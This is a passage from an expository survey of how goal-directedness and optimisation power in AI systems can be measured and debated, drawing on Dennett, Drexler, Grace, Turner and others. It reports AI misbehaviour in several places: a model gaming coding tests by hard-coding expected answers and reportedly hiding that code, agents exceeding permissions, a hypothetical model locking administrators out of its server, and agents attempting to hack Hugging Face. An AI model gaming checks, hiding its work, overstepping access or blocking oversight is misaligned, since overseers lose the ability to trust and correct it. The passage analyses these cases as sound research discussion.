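Dennett had already considered observers like this. He imagines Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street from the motions of particles. They can foresee every finger movement a stockbroker makes in ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But they miss a real pattern if they don't see that countless other finger movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. In a second example, a woman answers the telephone, learns that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss for dinner, and asks for a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her predicts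 that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian would find this success miraculous, because it has to calculate the whole journey to make the same prediction, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away.

This makes Dennett's view similar to Flint's. The arrival would still have happened if the route had changed in many ways, and Flint detects that same property by disturbing a system. Dennett says that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective".

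### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and moves towards it 90 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps.

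1. Choose a utility function. Here the mouse gets 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out how a creature with that utility function would behave at each level of competence. The formula, known as softmax, gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × utility), where e is about 2.718 and β is the level of competence. At β = 0 the creature chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best action.
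3. Find the value of β that best predicts what the mouse does. To grade a prediction, take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's action, and average this over the mouse's real behaviour.
4. Subtract the grade that random guessing would get.

Softmax is the right formula because it gives the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility. Using it therefore assumes nothing about the mouse except its average utility.

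| β | Predicted chance of moving towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.42 | 70% | 0.363 |
| 1.10 | 90% | 0.531 |
| 2.30 | 99% | 0.323 |

The best prediction matches the mouse's real rate of 90 per cent. Its grade is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.469. Random guessing between two actions gets −1, so the score is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. MacDermott and colleagues work the same example with a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and get 0.19 using natural logarithms, which is 0.28 bits. A perfect mouse scores 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A longer series of choices has a higher maximum because it provides more evidence.

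The score measures something narrower than predictability. A mouse that always turns left is completely predictable but scores 0 for wanting cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time. More awkwardly, a mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time scores 0.531, the same as one that finds it 90 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they think such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they mention that one could put a minus sign in front of the score.

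If nobody knows the utility function, one can try a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. The team tested both versions in a small grid world with a goal square, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards the edge. Agents that acted more randomly scored lower. The score for the official goal also fell when the experimenters enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four, because success was then easier and so weaker evidence of a goal. But the best score over many utility functions stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour very well.

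The choice of what to measure can change the result completely. If we record where the left-turning mouse ends up instead of whether it eats, it gets the maximum score for wanting to be on the left. Any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. They interpret a score as the *evidence* that the chosen variables provide of a goal, and a low score may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong variables. The score also reflects only the situations that arose during the test. Two almost identical agents can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different places.

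### Missing cheese and rival mice

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen go much further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They begin by removing the cheese from the example, which makes every path equally good, so a mouse hunting for cheese looks the same as a mouse wandering about. They infer that any agent counts as directed towards anything it can't influence. This doesn't follow from the formula, which gives both mice a score of 0. But the example does show that the score can miss a real goal. A hungry mouse may search hard for cheese that isn't there, and putting some cheese back would reveal how it differs from the wandering mouse.

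In their next case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. If the model records only where the mouse finishes, the mouse's choice makes no difference and the score is 0. If the model also records the route, some utility function over routes may give a high score. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole depends on what the modeller decided to include.

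Their question about how finely to specify a goal is harder to deal with. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or for later. In their parallel case, a language model blocks administrators' access to the server it runs on. It might be protecting its weights (the numbers set during training), finishing a job or keeping out one particular person. All three goals predict the block, but they predict different behaviour afterwards. An experimenter can separate any two goals by creating a situation where they conflict, but there will always be more candidates.

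MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's choices can affect a final target only through an intermediate step, the agent's score for the intermediate step is at least as high as its score for the target. A mouse that reaches cheese in order to eat it scores at least as high for reaching it as for eating it, so we can't tell from the score which one the mouse ultimately wants. This may not matter much for the risk argument, because an AI that gathers resources as a means to something else takes the same resources as one that pursues them for their own sake.

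Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each mouse smells the cheese and watches the other, and they move at the same time. If they are competing, the best move for each depends on what the other does. When one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The diagrams behind the score don't allow such loops. Game theorists can handle them, but the work grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This seriously limits exact measurement, especially for AI agents that deal with people and with one another. It is a weaker objection to ascribing goals at all, because chess players ascribe goals to opponents who are modelling them in return, and doing so narrows down the likely moves. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

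Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But a network's weights determine how it will sort any point. If the two tasks call for different sorting, anyone could identify a network's task by giving it a few points to sort. The experiment therefore shows only that their program couldn't extract this information from the weights. It is also debatable whether a network that sorts points has a goal.

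Another of their arguments against looking inside a system for its goal doesn't rely on the experiment. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow. Nothing in its head would then represent cheese, and what it was looking for would depend partly on what was yellow in its surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a model fits a system. They would rather observe AI agents in realistic simulations with other agents, without first deciding what goals the agents have. They admit that the simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

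### Agency relative to a frame

David Abel of Google DeepMind and colleagues make a broader claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They adopt a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to pursue it. They argue that checking each of these four conditions requires first making a choice, and call the four choices together a reference frame.

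For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put in our causal model. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° could have the goal of doing so. And a system that always responds to the same input in the same way can be understood either as adapting to its inputs or as following a fixed rule.

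*Agency in Physics* (2020) draws a similar conclusion from how physicists talk. A textbook may describe an agent compressing a gas with a piston, but wind pushing air down a mountain also compresses a gas. The "agent" is whichever system has physical connections that the description leaves out. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency is frame-dependent, it is a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes that genuine agency requires a particular class of information processing.

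Abel and colleagues give good reasons to think that we need a frame. They also make the stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary, but they propose that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which suggests a way to resist that claim. For example, we could draw the boundary of a language-model agent around the network alone, which produces text, or include the loop and the tools, which let the agent edit files and send messages. Both boundaries are legitimate, but only the second helps a company predict what will happen to its files.

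### Betting on patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) gives the fullest reply to the charge that goals exist only in the mind of the observer. Dennett prints a picture of 900 dots that form alternating black and white bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if only a few dots are wrong, it is much shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A creature with different eyes might not notice the bars, but the shorter description would still exist.

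His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. We could predict its next move by calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out its best move. The second method will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less work.

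So even if a goal-directedness score measures only the fit between a model and a system, the modeller can't choose how good the fit is. Dennett points out that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas. Both are human inventions, but only the chart shows where the rocks are. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept much of this, since they mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings, and don't reject the measures as useless.

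Dennett himself discusses a limit to his reply. Two people might interpret the same woman's beliefs and desires differently, each predicting her well overall and treating different failed predictions as noise. They could even disagree about a life-or-death decision. In his view, there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs. Similarly, "it wants to help its users" and "it wants its users' approval" might predict an AI's behaviour equally well in every test so far, but give different predictions of what it will do when a mistake is easy to hide. There is a fact about what it will do, even if there is none about which goal it had during the tests.

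More experiments can rule out some of the goals that might explain a system's behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour alone could in principle identify a goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. Those assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

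A system can be dangerous even if its goals are only a way of describing it and predicting what it will do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, recounts that the goal came from another AI agent, not a human. Someone who insists that software can't have goals could describe the same events as calculations in a network, but the attack would be just as real. Describing the agents as having goals is more useful to a defender, because it suggests that agents that fail to get in one way may try another.

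### Two mathematical pictures of an agent

If goals are part of how we describe a system, there may be more than one good mathematical language for them. Levine sets out two, both of which start with a world-model that describes how hidden states of the world produce what the agent observes and how its actions change those states. In the first, the agent is an expected utility maximiser. In the second, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, it is an active predictor. Its goal is a set of probabilities for what it will observe, and it acts to make those predictions come true. For example, a creature that assigns nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

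We can translate the second picture into the first by treating the logarithm of each probability as a utility. Suppose a creature's goal assigns a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Using natural logarithms, the utilities are about −0.11 and −2.30. If going indoors gives the creature an 80 per cent chance of warmth, its expected utility is 0.8 × (−0.11) + 0.2 × (−2.30), or about −0.55. If staying outside gives it a 30 per cent chance of warmth, its expected utility is about −1.64. The creature goes indoors whether we describe it as maximising utility or minimising surprise.

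The translation isn't complete, because an active predictor also values information for its own sake. A utility maximiser will check a thermometer only if the reading might help it achieve something else, but an active predictor has some reason to check anyway. Levine describes this as a substitute for planning that takes less computation. The maximiser's exact calculations would require enormous computing power, whereas an active predictor can use approximate beliefs.

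In both pictures, behaviour depends on the goal and the beliefs together, so it is difficult to infer either. McGregor and colleagues found that even the beliefs we ascribe can depend on the goal. For example, an agent might face a machine with two buttons, only one of which works, and want to press the working button at least once, without ever finding out whether it has. After pressing the left button, it should press the right one. It then behaves as though it were certain that the right button works, although an onlooker would still put the chance at 50 per cent. If the left button works, the agent has already succeeded and nothing it does now matters, so it can ignore that possibility.

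If we know an agent's utility function, we can sometimes work out its beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep choosing well when an experimenter changes their environment in many ways. Suppose such an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. The experimenter gradually makes the condition more common and notes when the agent switches treatments. At that point the two treatments must have equal expected utility, which gives an equation for the effects the agent expects them to have. By repeating this for other changes, the experimenter can recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility.

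We can't work out both a system's goal and its beliefs from its behaviour alone. Levine imagines a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly marks a motorway as the customer's address. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of blocking the motorway would do the same. To tell them apart, we could correct the first drone's map, give the second drone the same address and see where each lands.

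## The view that capable AI need not be an optimiser

A superhuman translation program would need to know a great deal about subjects such as history, psychology and chemistry, because people write about them. But it would have no use for a plan that extended beyond the text it was translating. On the third view, most capable AI could be like this. People who hold this view accept that someone could build a powerful optimiser, but they deny that being intelligent means being an optimiser, and they doubt that developers have good reason to build one.

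### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, replaces the single superintelligent agent with a large collection of services, each performing tasks of limited scope and duration. One might translate, another design engines, and a third check the designs for faults. Some would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything people want from AI. Some of the services produced this way would be agents, but agents would not drive the process.

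In many older accounts, an AI becomes superintelligent by rewriting itself. Drexler points out that AI research consists of tasks, such as searching for better network designs and testing them, that people can automate one by one. Advances in AI could then speed up further advances without any system modifying itself.

He also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit the instrumental convergence thesis. Even a superintelligent system could have the sole goal of translating one sentence, and preserving itself or acquiring more computers would then be wasted effort.

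But a goal with a narrow subject isn't enough. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that a system could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. So the task also needs limits on time and cost, and ideally a penalty for side effects. With such limits, better optimisation makes a system use resources more sparingly, just as Bostrom's paperclip maker stops recounting once a recount isn't worth the resources it uses.

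Soares has worried that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that it would not be sensible to hand over cancer research as one job, because the research involves developing techniques, running experiments, reviewing proposals, allocating money and overseeing trials. Different systems could do these jobs, with some checking the others' work for faults, and regulators would still have to approve the trials. No single system would both have the goal of curing cancer and be free to choose how to pursue it.

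Drexler doesn't conclude that AI services would be safe. He sees no bright line between safe services and dangerous agents, and thinks people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it. In one of his examples, a learning system with internet access has the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

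### Agents that don't maximise anything

Grace points out that exact utility maximisation takes too much computation for any physical system, so everything that pursues goals falls short of it, including people. She imagines a series of increasingly capable thermostats. The first has a better method for adjusting the heating, and the next also controls the windows. A much later one upgrades the house, buys research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a vast mining empire, all to keep the room at 68°F. The risk argument works only if AI is quite far along this series, and Grace doubts that usefulness alone would take it there.

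Besides her household robot built from simple rules, she describes much more sophisticated systems that aren't maximisers. An AI working for Walmart might make strategic plans and forecast the market while only "behaving like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable". It wouldn't develop nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, even if that would raise profits, because people in that role don't do such things. How reassuring this is depends on the role, since some people who try to make companies profitable commit fraud.

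### A day's programming without a ranking of the world

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its billing program from one database to another, which would take a good engineer a day. The agent could work like this:

1. It reads the instructions and the program, and writes a list of the parts that need to change.
2. It takes the first item on the list, edits the code and runs the tests for that part.
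3. If a test fails, it reads the error message, finds the line responsible and tries a correction of a kind that has fixed similar errors before.
4. If several corrections fail, it makes a note of the problem and asks the engineer.
5. When the list is empty, it runs all the tests, writes a summary and stops.

Nothing in this procedure ranks states of the world. Each item on the list is a local subgoal, and each test checks only a piece of code. The corrections are habits the agent learned in training. Even the foresight is mostly in the written list, as a novelist can foreshadow a murder by deciding on it first and then planting clues.

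The agent does have to recover from mistakes. If a job has 200 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of making no mistakes is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of success rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. MIRI is therefore right that long tasks require a system to notice obstacles and get round them. But the agent can make each repair by responding to a failed test, without comparing possible futures.

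The agent and the code together would still count as an optimising system under Flint's definition, because the code tends towards a working version despite errors. The example shows only that a system could do a long task competently without having an objective beyond that task. It doesn't show that today's models work this way internally.

It also doesn't show that such an agent would be safe. Suppose the new database rejects the agent's password. The agent might have learned to ask the engineer for help, or to search the company's files for a password that works. Neither habit requires it to rank possible states of the world, but the second could do a lot of harm. The agent's safety would depend on which habits training had strengthened.

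### Why should an AI have one fixed goal?

Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's paperclip maker each have a single goal that never changes. Most people have many aims and act on different ones in different situations, and a language model gets a new task with each conversation. Alexander Turner, who worked on the theorems about keeping options open, thinks AI systems could likewise develop many aims, each triggered by particular circumstances.

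The usual reply is that conflicting aims are wasteful. Suppose an AI assistant rents extra servers every morning to speed up a website, then cancels them every afternoon to save money. It keeps paying set-up fees and achieves neither aim. If it noticed this, it might adopt a single ranking that settled how much speed is worth how much money. (Coherence arguments generalise this point, while the "hot mess" theory suggests that more capable systems may become less consistent.)

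Turner agrees that many systems of this kind would become something like expected utility maximisers. But he argues that they would choose a utility function to serve the aims they already had. The assistant would reject a ranking if it foresaw that the ranking would lead it to shut down the website to save money. This is a good reason to doubt that a mixture of ordinary aims would turn into something bizarre. The argument is less reassuring if the AI never cared about people, or if it is bad at foreseeing what its new ranking implies.

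A temporary goal can also be dangerous. An agent that would do anything to finish today's job could cause a disaster today, even if its goal would have changed by tomorrow.

### Words that carry conclusions

Turner also complains that researchers use terms that presuppose their conclusions. "Reward" sounds like something an AI would enjoy and try to get more of. In reinforcement learning, it is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust a network, typically to make the actions that led to a high number more likely. If we call it an "update signal", it no longer seems obvious that a trained AI will pursue it.

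Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was doing, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but training hasn't given it any habit of pressing the button itself. The fact that training selects robots that get a lot of reward doesn't show that they seek reward, because if the robot gets reward only when rubbish goes into the bin, training selects just as strongly for putting rubbish in bins. Drexler likewise distinguishes between the rewards used in training and anything the trained system seeks.

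This argument is weaker for language models. They are trained on text about rewards and grading before reinforcement learning begins, so the later training may strengthen a tendency to reason about what will score well. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this, and says experiments must settle whether training has this effect.

The word "optimiser" causes a similar problem. A training algorithm optimises a network, but it doesn't follow that the network optimises anything. Turner accepts that people will build AIs that act autonomously to complete tasks, but not that these AIs will have the internal structure many risk arguments assume. If we call both kinds of system "goal-directed optimisers", evidence that AIs will act autonomously can look like evidence that they will have this structure. Better words won't make a dangerous system safe, though, because an agent can get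 round a security check whether or not we call it an optimiser.

### Competition and training

Drexler argued that general agents would offer "no compelling value" because AI services could do everything useful that agents could. He also expected people to keep strategic decisions for themselves. Even in an emergency, a leader could ask a superintelligent adviser for several excellent options and quickly choose one.

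Grace points out that this leaves out the work of directing the tool. The user has to look at the objective, decide what needs doing and ask the tool for each part, and a goal-directed system automates that work too. If a person spent five minutes approving each of the 200 steps in the database job, the approvals alone would take almost 17 hours, longer than an engineer would need to do the whole job. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to let the agent continue by itself.

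AI developers are pushing to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes this push to demand from users and excitement among investors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year.

But Grace's comparison with employers suggests that customers don't want unlimited agency. She expects the market to settle on systems that achieve most of what users want with tolerable side effects. Those systems will probably still have more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than their users. The market will also discourage only the harms that buyers notice in time.

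Training may produce behaviour that neither buyers nor developers want. The main example in *Aren't AIs just tools?* is Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it had to write code that would pass certain tests, it sometimes wrote code that just returned the answers the tests expected. Some users reported that it hid this code in other files. Yudkowsky and Soares say this happens because training rewards any cheating that a model gets away with.

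This could happen quickly. Suppose a model cheats on 5 per cent of its attempts and always passes when it does, but passes only 40 per cent of the time when it works honestly. Out of 100 attempts, 5 cheating ones and 38 honest ones pass. If developers train the model to imitate its successful attempts, it will cheat 5 times out of 43, or about 12 per cent of the time. If its honest work doesn't improve, three more rounds raise the figure to 25, 45 and then 67 per cent.

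Training on outcomes selects for behaviour that secures them, including behaviour nobody wants. But the calculation also fits Turner's account, because it works whether or not the model has passing tests as a goal. A habit of faking test results might be useless outside programming. For the risk argument to hold, such habits would have to broaden into a tendency to get results by whatever means work. Varied training could encourage this, because working out how each task is graded and exploiting any gaps would help with every task, while a trick for one kind of test helps only with that kind.

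### Organisations that optimise

An organisation could also optimise even if none of its parts does. A company might use separate AI services to design products, write adverts, set prices and answer complaints. Each service finishes its task and stops. Every month, the managers keep the versions that brought in the most profit and replace the others. If a regulator bans one advert, another soon replaces it. The company tends towards high profits despite such disturbances, although no service has profit as its goal.

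Drexler expected a world of AI services to show general tendencies towards self-preservation, better technology and more resources, as the global economy already does. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and thinks that treating them as the will of a single agent would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem. He is right about that, and a system made of many parts may give people more places to intervene. But a harmful tendency could do just as much damage without a single will behind it, and Drexler says that researchers need to study how to stop interacting services from behaving like a dangerous agent.

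### The 2019 forecast and late 2026

Drexler expected efficient AI systems to lack abilities that their tasks didn't require. He thought an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, just as a race car can't carry a load of passengers. This forecast has done badly. By late 2026, the same general models translate, write software and do advanced mathematics, and companies widely deploy them as agents, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Because a model used for translation may also be able to break into a computer, its safety depends on what it tends to do and what it has access to.

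Other parts of his account have proved more accurate. People still use general models for bounded jobs, and an agent can stop when its job is done. AI also does a growing share of AI research, much of it ordinary tasks such as writing code and running experiments, as he expected.

AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Often the target is a statement in a formal language, a computer checks every step, and success depends only on the proof. These results support Drexler's claim that great ability can serve a narrow task. They also show that Grace's rule-following robot is a poor model of today's best systems, because a system can't prove an open conjecture by repeating a route it already knows.

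We can learn much less about a system's objectives from its proofs. The same proof could come from a system that stops as soon as the checker accepts it or from one that would, like Minsky's chess player, take over more computers to improve its chances. The checker examines only the proof, so we can't use it to distinguish these systems. Day-long software jobs are more revealing because agents have opportunities to exceed their permissions, and some have done so. Even then, we would need to see what an agent does when someone cancels the job, and whether it pursues the same result in its next one.

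## Can the amount of optimisation be measured?

The risk argument is about systems that pursue an objective strongly enough to be dangerous, and the phrase "powerful optimiser" implies that some systems optimise more than others. Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how much a system optimises in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The calculation requires a ranking of outcomes, the outcome the system achieved, and a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without optimisation. We add up the default probabilities of every outcome at least as good as the one achieved. The optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that total.

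In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel give the example of a system that achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the default chance of doing as well is 1/4 and the score is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The score rises by one bit each time that chance halves, so a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits.

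The score depends on how improbable a result was, not on how much it matters. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides the fate of the world. If both settings are equally likely, putting the switch in the right position scores 1 bit, the same as making a coin land heads to win a penny. The score also depends on how many worse outcomes there could have been. Suppose a program that prefers small numbers has to print a whole number, so it prints 0. If every number the printer can produce is equally likely by default, the program scores 33 bits with a ten-digit printer and 66 with a twenty-digit one, although the task is no harder.

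Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence that something was optimising. One commenter replied that we also need to know how likely the result would be if an optimiser were at work. If the only possible optimiser always scores at least 100 bits, a result that scores 10 bits is evidence that it wasn't at work, even though the default chance of doing so well was 1 in 1,024.

### Why a ranking isn't enough

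Yudkowsky defined his measure for an outcome that has already happened. For an action with uncertain results, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel average the scores of the possible outcomes, but this can give a higher score to an action with a lower expected value. Their counterexample has three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4. Two of them are at least as good as 3, so getting 3 for certain scores −log₂(2/3) = 0.585 bits. Getting 4 scores −log₂(1/3) = 1.585 bits and getting 0 scores 0, so an even gamble between them scores 0.792 bits, although its expected value is only 2.

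| What the system does | Average utility | Average score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 3 for certain | 3 | 0.585 |
| Changes nothing | 2.33 | 0.723 |
| Gambles evenly between 0 and 4 | 2 | 0.792 |

The scores are in the reverse order of the utilities, and a system that changes nothing scores higher than one that reliably gets 3. This is because the measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the best outcome scores one bit more than the second best, however small the difference in value.

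Another approach, which Yudkowsky had suggested for cases where we know the utilities, is to measure how improbably good a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. This avoids averaging the scores, but it requires assigning each plan a default probability.

### Six requirements and what they imply

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon did for information, which was a vague idea until he gave it a precise measure. They listed six formal requirements for a measure that uses utilities:

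1. A small change in the probabilities or utilities changes the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If an agent chooses between two actions at random, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely it is to choose each.

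The second and third requirements follow from the fact that only ratios of differences between utilities are meaningful. Yudkowsky's measure meets both, as well as the sixth, but the table shows that it fails the fourth and fifth. It also fails the first, because raising the worst outcome's value from 2.99 to 3 would suddenly cut the score for getting 3 from 0.585 bits to zero.

Their Proposition 1 is that a measure meeting all six requirements is just expected utility, shifted and rescaled. The proof starts from the sixth requirement, which implies that an action's score is the average of scores attached to the individual outcomes. These outcome scores therefore work like a utility function. By the fifth requirement, they must rank every gamble in the same order as the original utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike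 can differ only by a shift and a positive stretch. The fourth requirement settles the shift, since the default must average zero. Only the stretch is left to choose:

score = (expected utility after the action − expected utility by default) ÷ scale

In the example, the default expected utility is 2.33. If the scale is 4, the gap between the best and worst outcomes, then getting 3 for certain scores 0.167, changing nothing scores 0, and the gamble scores −0.083. These scores rank the options correctly, but we already knew that ranking from the expected utilities.

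The proposition describes every measure that meets the requirements, but it doesn't prove that none of them is informative, because the scale may depend on the default probabilities and the utilities in complicated ways. Some scales are clearly poor, such as the gap between the best and worst utilities. Adding an impossible outcome worth −96 widens that gap to 100 and lowers the score for getting 3 from 0.167 to 0.007. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested dividing instead by the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution, which impossible outcomes don't affect. Getting 3 then scores 0.39. This version meets all six requirements as long as the default leaves some uncertainty about utility, but it compares an improvement with the usual variation in utility and doesn't measure how hard the improvement was to achieve. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel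 call their result "moderately strong evidence" that a measure meeting the six requirements won't be interesting.

We could instead drop a requirement, such as the fifth, which is questionable if optimisation power is supposed to reflect difficulty. It implies that, for someone who cares only about income, a menial job scores higher than a robbery that pays less, even though getting away with the robbery is harder. The reason to keep it is that we may not want to give an agent credit for doing difficult things that don't serve its goal.

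*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* compares agents over time by converting each state's rank into bits and adding up the bits. This method also leads back to expected value, since the best optimiser is then the one with the highest expected total reward.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops the sixth requirement. It starts with how much an action disturbs the default probabilities, for better or worse. The action's score is the *smallest* disturbance that would have produced at least as high an expected utility as the action did. If someone rearranges the furniture on the way to turning up the heating, moving the furniture adds nothing to the score.

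MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. For each outcome, we divide the default probability by the new one, take the base-2 logarithm and multiply it by the default probability. We then add the results to get the disturbance. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, and an action raises the chance of the good one to 90 per cent. The disturbance is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.737 bits. With only two outcomes, no smaller disturbance would make the good outcome as likely, so 0.737 bits is also the score.

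If an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take this action or do nothing, its chance of the good outcome is 70 per cent. Under the sixth requirement, the coin toss should score half of 0.737, or 0.368 bits, but it scores only 0.126 on Garrabrant's measure. The measure meets the other five requirements if we also score actions that make things worse. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel score such actions by subtracting the smallest disturbance that would restore the original expected utility, so an action that cuts the chance of the good outcome to 10 per cent scores −0.531 bits.

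The numbers depend heavily on which set of probabilities comes first in the divergence.

| Chance of the good outcome | Garrabrant's measure, in bits | With the probabilities swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.126 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 0.737 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.919 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |

An agent that makes the good outcome certain scores infinitely many bits on Garrabrant's measure, although a fair coin would produce that outcome half the time. Swapping the probabilities gives 1 bit, which is more sensible. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow other notions of disturbance, so anyone using the measure still has to choose one.

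### Bits without an absolute scale

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, found a link between utility and information that might supply a natural unit for measuring optimisation. Efficient codes use short descriptions for probable things and long ones for improbable things. Wentworth showed that, for any utility function over a finite set of outcomes, we can assign probabilities to the outcomes so that better ones are more likely. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the world in the code that is efficient for those probabilities.

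To build the code for outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, we make their probabilities proportional to 2⁰, 2³ and 2⁴, which are 1, 8 and 16. These add up to 25, so the probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The description of the outcome with utility 3 is 3 bits shorter than that of the outcome with utility 0, which matches the difference in utility.

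If we multiply all the utilities by ten, the agent's preferences don't change, but getting 3 instead of 0 now saves 30 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the link doesn't provide a useful measure of optimisation power, because each bit is just a relabelled unit of utility.

A commenter replied that real systems probably don't always take the best option but may only tend towards better ones, and that the strength of this tendency would set a scale. We can estimate that strength from behaviour, as the maximum entropy measure of goal-directedness does. But the estimate shows how consistently a system pursues a goal, and a mouse that always goes for the cheese can still have little effect on the world.

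### Imagining the optimiser away

Someone has to supply the default distribution for every measure that starts from one. *Meaning & Agency* (Demski 2023) discusses this problem using Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a passenger to the airport. A natural default is a driver who turns at random at each junction, but the passenger already believes the driver is competent. Given that belief, arriving was almost certain, so it scores close to zero bits.

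To get a useful default, we have to remove the driver's competence from our beliefs and leave everything else, such as the car and the roads, unchanged. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need to include an "agency detector". If so, we can use the measure to check a system we already suspect of optimising, but not to find optimisers in the first place.

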